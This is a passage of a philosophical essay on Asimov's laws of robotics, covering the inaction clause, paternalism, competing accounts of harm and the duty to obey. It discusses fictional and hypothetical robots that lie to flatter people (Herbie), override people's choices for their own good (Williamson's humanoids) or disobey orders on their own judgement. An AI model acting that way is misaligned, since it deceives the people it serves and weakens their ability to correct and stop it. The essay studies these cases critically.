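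Losing the excuse also doesn't make failing to rescue as bad as injuring, because the victim's rights give the ban on injuring its extra weight. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) argues that driverless cars differ from human drivers in ways that affect how this distinction applies and how much it matters. People know how to tell who is responsible for what an ordinary car does, but Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* points out that they have no settled way to do this for a self-driving car. The article still insists on some constraint against such cars doing harm, but leaves its exact form open.

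### A duty that never ends

Once the burden on the rescuer no longer limits the duty to prevent harm, it is difficult to find another limit. Moor gives two examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Robots built to serve us might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent. Or a robot assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the First Law requires a robot to minimize the probability of anyone coming to harm, the other two laws would never come into play. The robot could always do something more to change that probability, if only by a microscopic amount, so it would always be occupied with the First Law.

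In an invented example, a household robot can spend the next hour cooking lunch, as its owner has ordered, or checking the flat yet again for frayed wires and wet floors. The chance that somebody gets hurt during the hour is 1 in 10,000 if the robot cooks, and lower by 1 in 100 million if it checks. A robot that must minimise the risk will check, and it will face the same choice an hour later. At 8,760 hours a year, it would have to keep checking for about 11,400 years to prevent one injury on average, and it would never cook its owner's lunch in that time.

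A robot that is only forbidden to injure people could have the opposite problem. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Someone might object that our actions are just as likely to bring unforeseen benefits. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good has no special weight to set against doing harm, as reported in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025). Unruh proposes that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk, as judged beforehand. This would let the robot move about, but lunch would still not get cooked under the inaction clause, because the frayed wires are a risk that can be judged beforehand.

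The obvious fix is to have the robot ignore any reduction in risk below a threshold, say one in a million, so that it can cook lunch. But small risks add up across robots. If a million robots each passed up a reduction of just under one in a million every hour, nearly one extra person would get hurt every hour on average. A threshold for probability alone also ignores how many people are in danger. A gas leak with a one in two million chance of killing a thousand people is worth a quick check, even if that delays lunch. And any threshold allows an order for lunch to outweigh a small risk to somebody's life, which Asimov's ranking forbids.

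Designers could instead give each robot a limited area of responsibility. A lifeguard has to watch her own stretch of beach, and nobody blames her for a drowning in the next county. A robot that answered only for its own household would not roam the world, although it might still check the wiring all day. But it would have no duty to help people outside its area, including the child in the pond. Designers could add a duty to deal with any emergency the robot comes across. That would be manageable for a robot with two cameras on its head, but one connected to every camera in a city would come across thousands of emergencies a day.

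A robot could instead wait to be asked for help. The physicists on the space station would never ask, so the robots would leave them in peace. But babies and unconscious people can't ask, people who don't know about the poison in the teapot wouldn't know to ask, and a violent husband can frighten his wife into keeping quiet. A robot could offer help first and assume that anyone unable to answer would accept it. This works well if there is time to talk, which there isn't when a car is coming.

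The repairs work better in combination. A robot that ignored trivial risks, acted on obvious dangers nearby and asked first when it could would behave much like a decent passer-by. But someone would have to set the threshold for risk and the boundaries of the robot's duty, and the inaction clause gives no guidance on how much weight to give safety.

### Protecting people from themselves

Asking first also matters because the clause requires a robot to prevent harm even when the person in danger has chosen the risk. Acting on it can therefore be paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good and against their will. Those people couldn't stop the robot by ordering it to, because the First Law would override the order.

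In "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding* four months after "Little Lost Robot", Jack Williamson imagined where this might lead. His robots, the humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over all work and will not let people drive, use sharp tools or do much else that might hurt them. People sit with folded hands because they have nothing left to do. The humanoids operate on the brains of those who can't be happy under this care, and the inventor who tried to stop them wakes from the operation grateful.

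The story exaggerates, and real care robots are far from being able to perform brain surgery. But the humanoids competently follow a rule much like Asimov's, without malfunctioning or rebelling, so making robots more capable would not solve the problem. Moor makes a similar point with the example of a robot that may be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, though she may still rightly prefer to decide for herself.

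The philosopher Tom Sorell applies this to the care of older people in a 2017 article for The Conversation. He accepts that Asimov's laws suit a care robot whose main goal is to keep somebody safe. But people often want such a robot so that they can keep living independently, and then it has to let them take risks. Falls are an everyday hazard after 65, but an old man may reasonably choose to live with the effects of a fall rather than with constant monitoring. Sorell thinks the robot should let him go for a steep walk if he wants to, although the First Law would require it to interfere. He also thinks the robot should not report him to his family.

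Sorell limits this to competent adults and to decisions that result in only minor injury. The second limit is hard for a robot to apply because it has to act before it knows the result. The same stumble may bruise one person and break another's hip. If the robot must prevent any walk that might end in serious injury, it will prevent most walks, and people will lose the independence that Sorell wants to protect. It would be better to let competent people take serious risks too, just as we let forty-year-olds climb mountains, and to have the robot warn them and call an ambulance if they fall.

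A defender of the First Law can reply that losing control of one's own life is itself a harm. A robot that locked the front door to prevent harm would then also be causing it, and the humanoids would be violating their own directive. This is a fair answer to Williamson, but it gives the robot many more duties. It must weigh a broken wrist against a lost walk, and the law provides no way to compare them. It must protect people's freedom from others, so it might have to stop a daughter from hiding her father's car keys. It must also protect their future freedom from their present choices, which could mean confiscating cigarettes or barring a young woman from entering a convent, and the robot would again be acting paternalistically, this time to protect autonomy.

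It is better to treat a competent person's refusal as ending the robot's duty to help than as one more harm to weigh. Quinn's defence of the ban on injuring supports this. He argued that a person's body is his own only if he has a say over what others do to it, even when they would gain more than he would lose. A man who has this say can also refuse to be rescued, so one of the best reasons for the First Law's ban on injuring people is also a reason to limit its duty to prevent harm. The old man may take his walk, and the robot may offer him its arm. The robot must still judge whether he is competent that morning, and whether his refusal at the gate still holds once he is lying in the road.

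## What counts as harm

The First Law forbids a robot to "injure" people or let them come to "harm", but it defines neither word. A robot therefore can't tell from the law whether a lost walk is a harm, which it has to know before it can weigh one against a broken wrist. Asimov saw this problem early, and in "Liar!" a telepathic robot causes trouble because it takes a very broad view of harm.

The robot, Herbie, is telepathic and knows that Susan Calvin is secretly in love with a colleague, Milton Ashe. He tells her that Ashe loves her too, and tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both claims are false, and Ashe is about to marry someone else. Calvin works out that Herbie counts hurt feelings and disappointed hopes as harm, so he has been telling people what they want to hear. Bogert and Lanning still want to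 know what manufacturing error made him telepathic. Herbie knows, but telling them would wound their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem they couldn't. Keeping quiet would also harm them, by frustrating them. Calvin, angry and humiliated, repeats both halves of the dilemma to him until his mind breaks down.

Herbie was right to count hurt feelings, since a robot that ignored them could taunt a child all day without breaking the First Law. But he looked only at the next few minutes. His lie made Calvin happy for a while and then hurt her more than the truth would have. His collapse at the end had a different cause. He treated any pain as harm, whatever the alternative, so both answering and staying silent counted as harm and he had no permissible choice. He would not have got stuck if he had asked whether answering would leave each man worse off than silence would. If silence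 would hurt Lanning more than the answer, then answering does not harm him in this sense, even if it hurts him.

### Worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual account of harm, an event harms you if you are worse off than you would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it as an account of *overall* harm, which counts all the event's good and bad effects. It fits many ordinary judgements. A doctor who slows a fatal illness does not harm her patient, even if he is weaker in December than in January, because without her he would have been dead by June. A thief who steals a little from a rich man harms him, even though the man is still very well off.

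The account has trouble with pre-emption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome just before another would have. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of Alice, who robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

The counterfactual account could allow a machine to do terrible things. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone near two camps, one holding civilian refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone can't distinguish the camps, and its decision depends only on what will happen to the refugees. They will die if it does nothing, so it bombs one of the camps and hits the refugees. On the counterfactual account it has not harmed them,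 because they would have died anyway. A murderer could exploit the same reasoning by sending two robots after a victim, each ready to shoot if the other does not. The robot that fired would not have harmed the victim on this account, because the other would have shot him.

The account also counts failures to benefit people as harms. In a much-discussed case, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off without that decision, so on this account it harms him, though hardly anyone would say so. If the account were true, the ban on injuring people would forbid a robot to withhold anything that might benefit someone, and the inaction clause would add nothing.

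One remedy is to choose the comparison more carefully. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, argues that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. On this account, Batman did not harm Robin, because he did nothing to him. This suits the First Law quite well, because only what the robot does counts as injuring, and the inaction clause covers standing by. But people can come to harm when nobody has done anything to them, so the inaction clause needs a different baseline. Immerman's account on its own does not help with pre-emption either, since Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice had done nothing to him.

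Other philosophers drop the comparison and say that to harm people is to put them in a bad state. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that mice can certainly be harmed though they probably have no wills, and that a parent's order to get out of the mud clashes with a child's will without harming her. He then considers a broader version, in which people suffer harm when their health, friendships or some other part of their well-being falls below an acceptable level. This version misses the harm to a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence, which is not a bad state. It also has trouble with a wizard who replaces your torn-off arm with a mediocre one that aches when you raise it, because he has given you a bad arm but has not harmed you. Rabenberg concludes that we need to know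 how a state came about, as well as how bad it is.

### Should we give up the word?

Ben Bradley argued in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) that philosophers should stop trying to repair these accounts. Rabenberg sets out Bradley's list of seven things we could reasonably want from an account of harm. It should fit the clear cases, cover babies and animals as well as healthy adults, and not assume that harming is wrong. It should find something all harms have in common and work with any theory of what makes a life go well. It should also explain why harm is worth worrying about when we look after our own interests, and why it makes sense to have moral constraints against causing it.

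Bradley thought that no account meets all these demands, and the attempts above suggest why. The counterfactual account meets most of them but gets clear cases wrong. We could fix the golf club case by adding that Batman harms Robin only if he *owed* him the clubs, but then we would need to know what is wrong before we could say what is harmful. Shiffrin's account explains why harm matters to people but doesn't cover harm to mice. A list of bad things that happen to people could fit every case without explaining what those things have in common. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it.

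Rabenberg replies that the demands are guidelines, not conditions that an account must meet in full. Some are also too strict on one reading. If harm must always be worth serious thought, a stubbed toe is not a harm. If there must be a firm constraint against every harm, it is hard to see how an account could also avoid assuming that harming is wrong. This reply weakens Bradley's argument, since an account that does not meet an excessive demand has not failed. But it doesn't save the counterfactual account, because fitting the clear cases is the one demand that nobody can relax very far.

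In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg accept that the counterfactual account of harm and its main causal rival are probably both false. They propose instead that harming someone means having a negative influence on her well-being. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) addresses the doubts of philosophers such as Bradley about whether the concept is fit for moral theory. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends what it calls the standard account against Alastair Norcross, who holds that an act is harmful only compared with some alternative, which depends on the context of the conversation. If the defence succeeds, we can call some acts harmful without first naming the alternative.

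Bradley's advice to stop using the word "harm" is easier for a philosopher to follow than for a robot's designer. A philosopher can write about pain, death and broken promises separately, but if a designer replaced the First Law with a list of forbidden results, somebody would have to decide which results to include.

### A list for software

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to build such a list into planning software, which works out the steps needed to reach a goal. They worried about machines that did exactly what people asked. A program told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files, and a construction robot told to fill a pothole might leave its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

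They proposed two kinds of instruction. A *dont-disturb* instruction names a condition that, if it holds when the program starts, must still hold after every step of the plan. A *restore* instruction lets the program break the condition along the way, for example by opening a drawer, but the program must restore it by the end unless its orders require otherwise. A person can therefore order the program to leave the drawer open, but no order can override a *dont-disturb* condition.

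Suppose the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before the program adds a step to its plan, it checks whether the step would violate the condition. If so, it can look for a way to prevent the bad effect, do something that makes the effect harmless, or drop the step. For example, it can copy a file to tape before deleting it. If it is ordered to free disk space and cannot do so without destroying valuable files, it must refuse, as Asimov's ranking requires.

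This works because Weld and Etzioni made the program's world simple. The program knows everything relevant at the start, its actions have predictable effects, and nothing changes unless the program changes it. In such a world, being worse off than before is the same as being worse off than if the program had done nothing. There is no second thief, so pre-emption cannot arise, and no illness gets worse by itself. A hospital robot would need to separate the damage it did from what the disease would have done anyway.

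Weld and Etzioni left the inaction clause mostly untouched. They considered extending their instructions to other people's actions, so that the program would stop Sam from deleting his own files or clean up after him. But without information about Sam's goals, the program might tidy away his work before he had finished. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The program might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers if it could not fully observe its world.

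People must supply every condition on the list, because the program contains no account of why losing a thesis is worse than losing a shopping list. Weld and Etzioni noted that users may differ on what counts as harm, and that some tasks can't be done without some loss. They left open how much loss is acceptable.

### Equal recovery, unequal harm

Richens and colleagues measure how much harm an action does in a world that also changes by itself. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The table gives the average results for 100 patients, assuming a treatment is as likely to work on those who would have recovered without it as on those who would not.

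| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

A robot that looked only at recovery rates would be indifferent between the two treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To capture this, they compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a *default action*, here no treatment. They also need a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. With the notation slightly simplified, the harm is:

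h(a, x, y) = Σ P(z | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, z) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the agent's action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the actual outcome and *ā* the default action. The sum runs over every outcome *z* that the default might have produced. *P* is the probability that it would have produced *z*, given what actually happened, and *U* is the utility. The "max" limits harm to cases in which the person would have done better under the default. If recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

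The same comparison gives expected benefits of 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting harm from benefit leaves 0.3 for each treatment, which is why their recovery rates are equal. Richens and colleagues break the tie by subtracting the harm again, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) that represents how averse the agent is to causing harm. Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

The formula does not determine λ, and choosing it is a moral decision. Suppose a better version of Treatment 2 cured 85 patients in 100 and killed 15, of whom 7.5 on average would have recovered untreated. It would score 85 − 7.5λ, against 80 for Treatment 1, so the robot should use it only if λ is below two-thirds. If λ is zero, a death from the drug counts the same as a death from the disease, which fits the First Law because it ranks injuring people and letting them come to harm equally. A very large λ comes close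 to a strict ban on injuring people.

Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to manage an $80 investment with an uncertain return. A sufficiently risk-averse assistant will cancel the investment, even though she could expect to gain. It will never make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant may make the trade and never lowers her expected return.

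The difference can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a statistical model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, using data from clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, but with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. They found that a lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent. These figures depend on the model being right about how each patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can observe directly in patients who took it.

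For the same reason, they doubt that a machine could learn to avoid harm just by scoring actions and their outcomes. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any such scoring rule will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the machine retrains after the change. The proof doesn't show that a robot is likely to meet such a change, but it does suggest that a robot needs some grasp of what would have happened if it had acted differently, in addition to a record of actual outcomes.

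Richens and colleagues handle the robbery by ignoring the effect that Alice's theft had on Eve. Eve did not rob Bob, so they hold that fixed and ask what would have happened if Alice hadn't robbed him either. He would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. They admit this method does not suit every case. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. If we ignore the effect on Eve, Alice seriously harmed Bob, although she seems to have spared him something worse. Yet this case has the same causal structure as one in which Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars and so prevents Eve from stealing both. In that case, Alice does seem to harm him.

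They therefore let the user of the formula decide which effects to include, and they hold that there is no single answer to whether Alice harmed Bob. That is reasonable for a philosopher classifying cases afterwards, but the drone's designers have to decide before it fires whether to count the rebels' attack, and the refugees' lives may depend on their decision.

### Choosing the default

The formula also requires a default action, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing one. They would compare a drug with no treatment, but a negligent doctor with one who followed the clinical guidelines. A passing stranger who does not treat a dying patient has only failed to benefit him, because the default for strangers is to do nothing. Similarly, a friend who keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob does not harm him, but a shop assistant who keeps clubs Bob has already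 paid for harms him.

These judgements seem right, but they depend on what each person owed the other. The doctor and the shop assistant had duties that the stranger and the friend did not. A robot would therefore need to know its duties before it could measure harm, but it was supposed to learn those duties from the First Law.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

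- The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They test for causation by changing the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In a case from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. If we remove the heart attack but keep the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

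Whether withholding a gift counts as harm depends on the default level. Going without new golf clubs puts Robin below the default if he has been Batman's loyal caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, but not if he has no reason to expect them. A waiter whose customer leaves no tip is below the default in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about. People who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree on all the facts and differ only about the default.

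Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it will crash in 8. It swerves into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob, if the default is for him to escape uninjured. But they count harm as *strict* only if the alternative would not have been even worse for him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, and an alert was a real option, the car strictly harmed him.

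This is useful to a court, which can hear both sides and decide which options and defaults to accept. The car has only 8 seconds, so somebody must settle its options and defaults in advance, and the manufacturer has an interest in leaving out the option that would put it at fault.

Each group has found cases where the other's baseline gives the wrong answer. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, she did no harm under Richens and colleagues' formula, although she plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment. They describe an officer who does not swim out to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer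 doesn't, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the sniper waiting for a rescue attempt never fired, an attempt would have saved him. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him. In both cases a person can see which comparison is sensible, but a robot could not work it out from either definition.

The utilities raise a similar problem, because someone's preferences have to set them. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they allow that a parent's view might count instead when a child goes without ice cream. Herbie would have needed utilities for Calvin's humiliation and Lanning's pride, and it is unclear who should have supplied them.

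### Net harm and consent

A rescue can injure the person it saves. In an example from Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river by the arm and accidentally breaks it. Beckers and colleagues think that whether Veronica harmed Betty depends on whether a gentler rescue was possible and on which outcome is taken as the default. If the default is that Betty drowns, Veronica did not harm her. They find this default quite defensible, since presumably all that matters to Betty is getting out alive. It is less defensible for a rescue robot with strong and precise hands, because people could reasonably expect it to save her without breaking her arm.

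The same issue arises when people ask for pain. In Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, law professor Ryan Calo and philosopher Patrick Lin discuss a robot that hurts people for their sexual pleasure. Calo points out that if any pain broke the First Law, a robot could not drag an injured person out of a burning building. Lin suggests the law should often concern *net* harm. A child may hate having a tooth drilled, but the dentist is saving her from something worse.

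The counterfactual account measures net harm, and it handles surgery well. A surgeon cuts her patient open, but he ends up better off than he would have been without the operation. Beckers and colleagues add that this holds even if the operation brings only temporary relief. The patient is still below the default of good health, but the surgeon could not have restored him to it.

But a net benefit is not enough to justify hurting someone. Rabenberg mentions another of Shiffrin's examples, in which surgeons break a healthy patient's arm without his consent to give him some great benefit. The patient benefits overall, so a First Law that forbade only net harm would let a robot do the same. It would also let a robot operate on a competent adult who had refused.

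Consent can justify an injury that brings no net benefit. Calo compares the robot with a boxer. The law of battery forbids unwanted harmful touching, but no court would convict a boxer for punching an opponent who agreed to fight. In *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?*, Lin separates harming people from wronging them. He would wrong you without harming you if he secretly read your diary and made no use of it, while knocking out your tooth with a fair punch in a boxing match would be a harm but not a wrong.

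Lin defends the robot both because the pleasure outweighs the pain and because the person asked for it. Often only one of these reasons applies. The boxer is no better off for losing a tooth, so only his consent excuses the punch. If the child in the dentist's chair doesn't consent, only the benefit to her (and her parents' permission) excuses the drilling. A robot would need to rely mainly on consent with people who can decide for themselves and on benefit with those who can't.

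The Three Laws make no exception for consent. A boxer's request to be hit is an order, and the First Law overrides orders, so a robot sparring partner would have to refuse. People who consent to an injury still seem to be harmed by it. Rabenberg thinks that masochists are harmed by what they do to themselves, although they want it. A robot that believed an injured boxer had suffered no harm would also see no reason to get him treatment. It is better to count the injury as a harm and make consent an exception to the First Law's ban. The exception would need limits for people who agree while drunk or under pressure, and for those who ask to die.

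The robot would also have to notice when consent ends. Lin says that if it carried on despite the person's protests, and without good reason, it would wrong the person and break the Second Law. He thinks machine learning might help a robot grasp an idea as subtle as harm without anyone explicitly defining it. But people would still have to check what the robot had learned, and they could do that only if they understood harm well enough.

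## The duty to obey

People need to be able to stop a robot that has learned the wrong idea of harm. The Second Law gives them that power, except where obeying would break the First Law. Susan Calvin compared an obedient robot to a good man who defers to proper authority. But such a man usually has some reason to trust those he obeys, while the Second Law requires a robot to obey whether or not it has any reason to trust the person giving the order.

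### Why a robot should obey

The best reason for the law is that nobody yet knows how far to trust a robot's judgement. A hospital learns what a new surgeon can do from her exams and supervised operations, but a robot may do a thousand routine jobs well and then fail at the next for no apparent reason. If it obeys, a person can at least step in. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car going too fast in the snow, which should certainly give way when its owner tries to take over. They add that a highly capable machine that ignores commands could damage property, kill people or even threaten humanity.

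This argument holds even if people judge no better than robots, because stopping a robot by mistake usually does little harm, while being unable to stop it can do a great deal. It therefore supports obeying "stop" much more strongly than obeying "start the bulldozer". The Second Law weakens it by giving way to the First. A robot that wrongly believes somebody will get hurt if it stops must carry on, so people lose control of it just when its idea of harm is mistaken.

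Obedience can also make clear who is responsible. If a man tells his robot to cut down his neighbour's hedge, the neighbour knows whom to blame, but if the robot decided to do it, the owner, the maker and the programmer can each blame the others. However, an order settles responsibility only if the person who gave it knew roughly what would follow. A guest who says "clear the table" is not to blame when the robot throws away the passports lying on it.

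Finally, people want robots that do what they ask. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) recounts an old joke about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer and twenty minutes later learns that Willie meant to fetch one but decided to do something else. He sends it back to the manufacturer. Wanting a robot that does what it is asked is a good reason for it to obey the people it is there to help, but no owner wants it to help a burglar too.

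### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when one person has authority over another. Its main idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the normal justification thesis, is that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly. If a hiker wants to see a glacier and get home alive, and is more likely to do both by following her mountain guide's instructions, the guide has authority over her on the mountain.

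Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. The person in authority must base his orders on an attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to those who must obey. Getting the decision right must also matter more than making it oneself, which is why the guide has no authority over whom the hiker marries.

In Raz's view, an order that meets these conditions, unlike advice, *pre-empts* some of the other reasons, so the person who receives it should stop weighing them. If a manager tells an employee to do the invoices first, the employee shouldn't reopen the question just because doing the filing first would be slightly more efficient. But the manager's authority is limited, and the employee may still refuse a dangerous or immoral task.

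To apply the test to a robot, we have to decide whose reasons count, because a robot that is only a product has none of its own. The natural answer is the reasons of the people its actions affect. A robot in an operating theatre would then defer to the surgeon about where to hold a clamp, but not to a visitor who wandered in. If it caught prescription errors more reliably than a tired doctor, it should question the doctor's dose. On this view, a robot owes people less deference on such matters as its judgement improves, whereas the Second Law requires the same obedience from every robot, however good its judgement.

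The condition about deciding for oneself also gives a robot a reason to obey people whose judgment is worse than its own, such as the woman in Moor's example who would rather choose her own meals. This reason doesn't weaken as robots improve, but it applies only to orders people give about their own lives.

Robert Paul Wolff rejected obedience altogether. He held that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, so she fails in her duty whenever she does something just because someone told her to. Raz replied that relying on a good authority is like relying on advice or a technical device, since we use our own judgement to choose whom to follow. That reply is a good defence of the hiker, who chose her guide, but it doesn't help the Second Law, because a robot that must obey every human being never makes such a judgement. A defender of the law would have to say instead that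 a robot is not a moral agent and so has no duty to judge for itself.

Raz's test may also give authority to too many people. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that the test fails to deny legitimacy to expert dictators. A passing landscape gardener may know much better than you what your garden needs, but your robot should not dig up your lawn because she tells it to. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz set out to answer critics, some of whom think that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. For robots, ownership or employment could provide something similar. A robot would then need to consider whether the speaker is entitled to give the order, as well as whether the speaker is likely to be right.

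A robot would also need to know who is speaking. Raz came to hold that an authority must be knowable to its subjects. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the condition. The condition is a practical one for a robot, which can't obey the surgeon and refuse a visitor in borrowed scrubs unless it can tell them apart.

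### What the Second Law leaves out

The Second Law requires a robot to obey any human, regardless of ownership, role or competence, so a burglar can order a robot to open the safe and carry the silver to his van. A child can give orders too. Milli and colleagues think that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident, but the law would forbid this only because of the danger. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that making computers and software obey everyone would create an enormous mess.

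If anyone may command a robot, orders will conflict. Suppose one passenger on a train tells the robot attendant to open the window and another tells it to close the window. The robot can't obey both, and the law doesn't specify whether it should follow the first order, the latest, or the one from the person sitting nearer. If it follows the latest, it will keep opening and closing the window for as long as both passengers repeat their orders.

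A robot may refuse only orders that conflict with the First Law. It would have to obey a landlord who told it to shred a tenant's receipts before a court hearing, a driver who wanted to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street, and a homeowner who asked it to paint over the windows. We expect more of people under orders. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interviewer compares robots to soldiers, who train to follow orders but should also use their judgement if an order seems illegal, and the roboticist Gordon Briggs agrees.

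It is better to state separately that a robot may refuse seriously unjust or illegal orders than to stretch the word "harm" to cover them. A defender could say that shredding the receipts harms the tenant by losing her the case, but almost any order leaves somebody slightly worse off. If the robot buys the last loaf in the shop, the next customer goes without. The more kinds of loss count as harm, the fewer orders the robot has to obey and the less useful it becomes.

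### A robot that works out what you want

Foolish orders are harder to deal with, because people often ask for something they don't really want. Milli and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of one person supervising one robot. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot's aim is to give her what she values, but only she knows what that is. The value of an action *a* depends on its features:

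R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

If the action is making a drink, φ₁ might be the amount of caffeine and φ₂ the amount of milk. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ represent how much she likes or dislikes each. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

The person also makes mistakes. She is more likely to order an action the more she values it, but she sometimes orders a worse one:

P(she orders a) ∝ exp(R(a)/β)

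The number β measures how unreliable her orders are. When it is close to zero, she almost always orders what is best for her, and when it is very large, she orders at random. The robot estimates her weights from her past orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, and then does whatever is best according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys. A robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more value it produces, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot can only have an advantage if it sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best possible use of the person's past orders never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it should always obey only if the person never makes a mistake.

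Suppose, in a much simpler case than theirs, that a robot makes Maria a cup of coffee every morning, either regular or decaf. The one she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She is half asleep and orders the right one only 80 per cent of the time. At first the robot has no idea which she prefers, so it treats her first order as 80 per cent likely to be right and obeys.

After ten mornings she has ordered decaf eight times and regular twice. Each order for decaf multiplies the odds that she prefers it by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each order for regular divides them by four, so the odds are now 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of decaf. When she orders regular on the eleventh morning, the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot makes decaf. Over the next hundred mornings, an obedient robot would give her the coffee she prefers about 80 times, while this robot would do so nearly every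 time. Its advantage is about 0.2 a cup, and it obeys about 80 per cent of her orders.

Now suppose that Maria never makes a mistake. She wants decaf after a good night and regular after a bad one, and she sleeps badly one night in five. The robot's model doesn't include sleep. It sees the same eight orders for decaf and two for regular, treats the two as mistakes, and makes decaf every morning. It is now right about 80% of the time, while an obedient robot would always be right. Its earlier advantage over the obedient robot has become a loss of 0.2 a cup, and Maria can't get a regular coffee when she wants one.

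Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that simply obeyed. This makes sense because a robot that keeps track of sleep, weather and the day of the week has more ways to explain a surprising order without treating it as a mistake. A model can also be too crude for the robot to follow even the first order. If a robot assumes that people want either as much milk as possible or as little as possible, nobody can get it to pour a medium amount.

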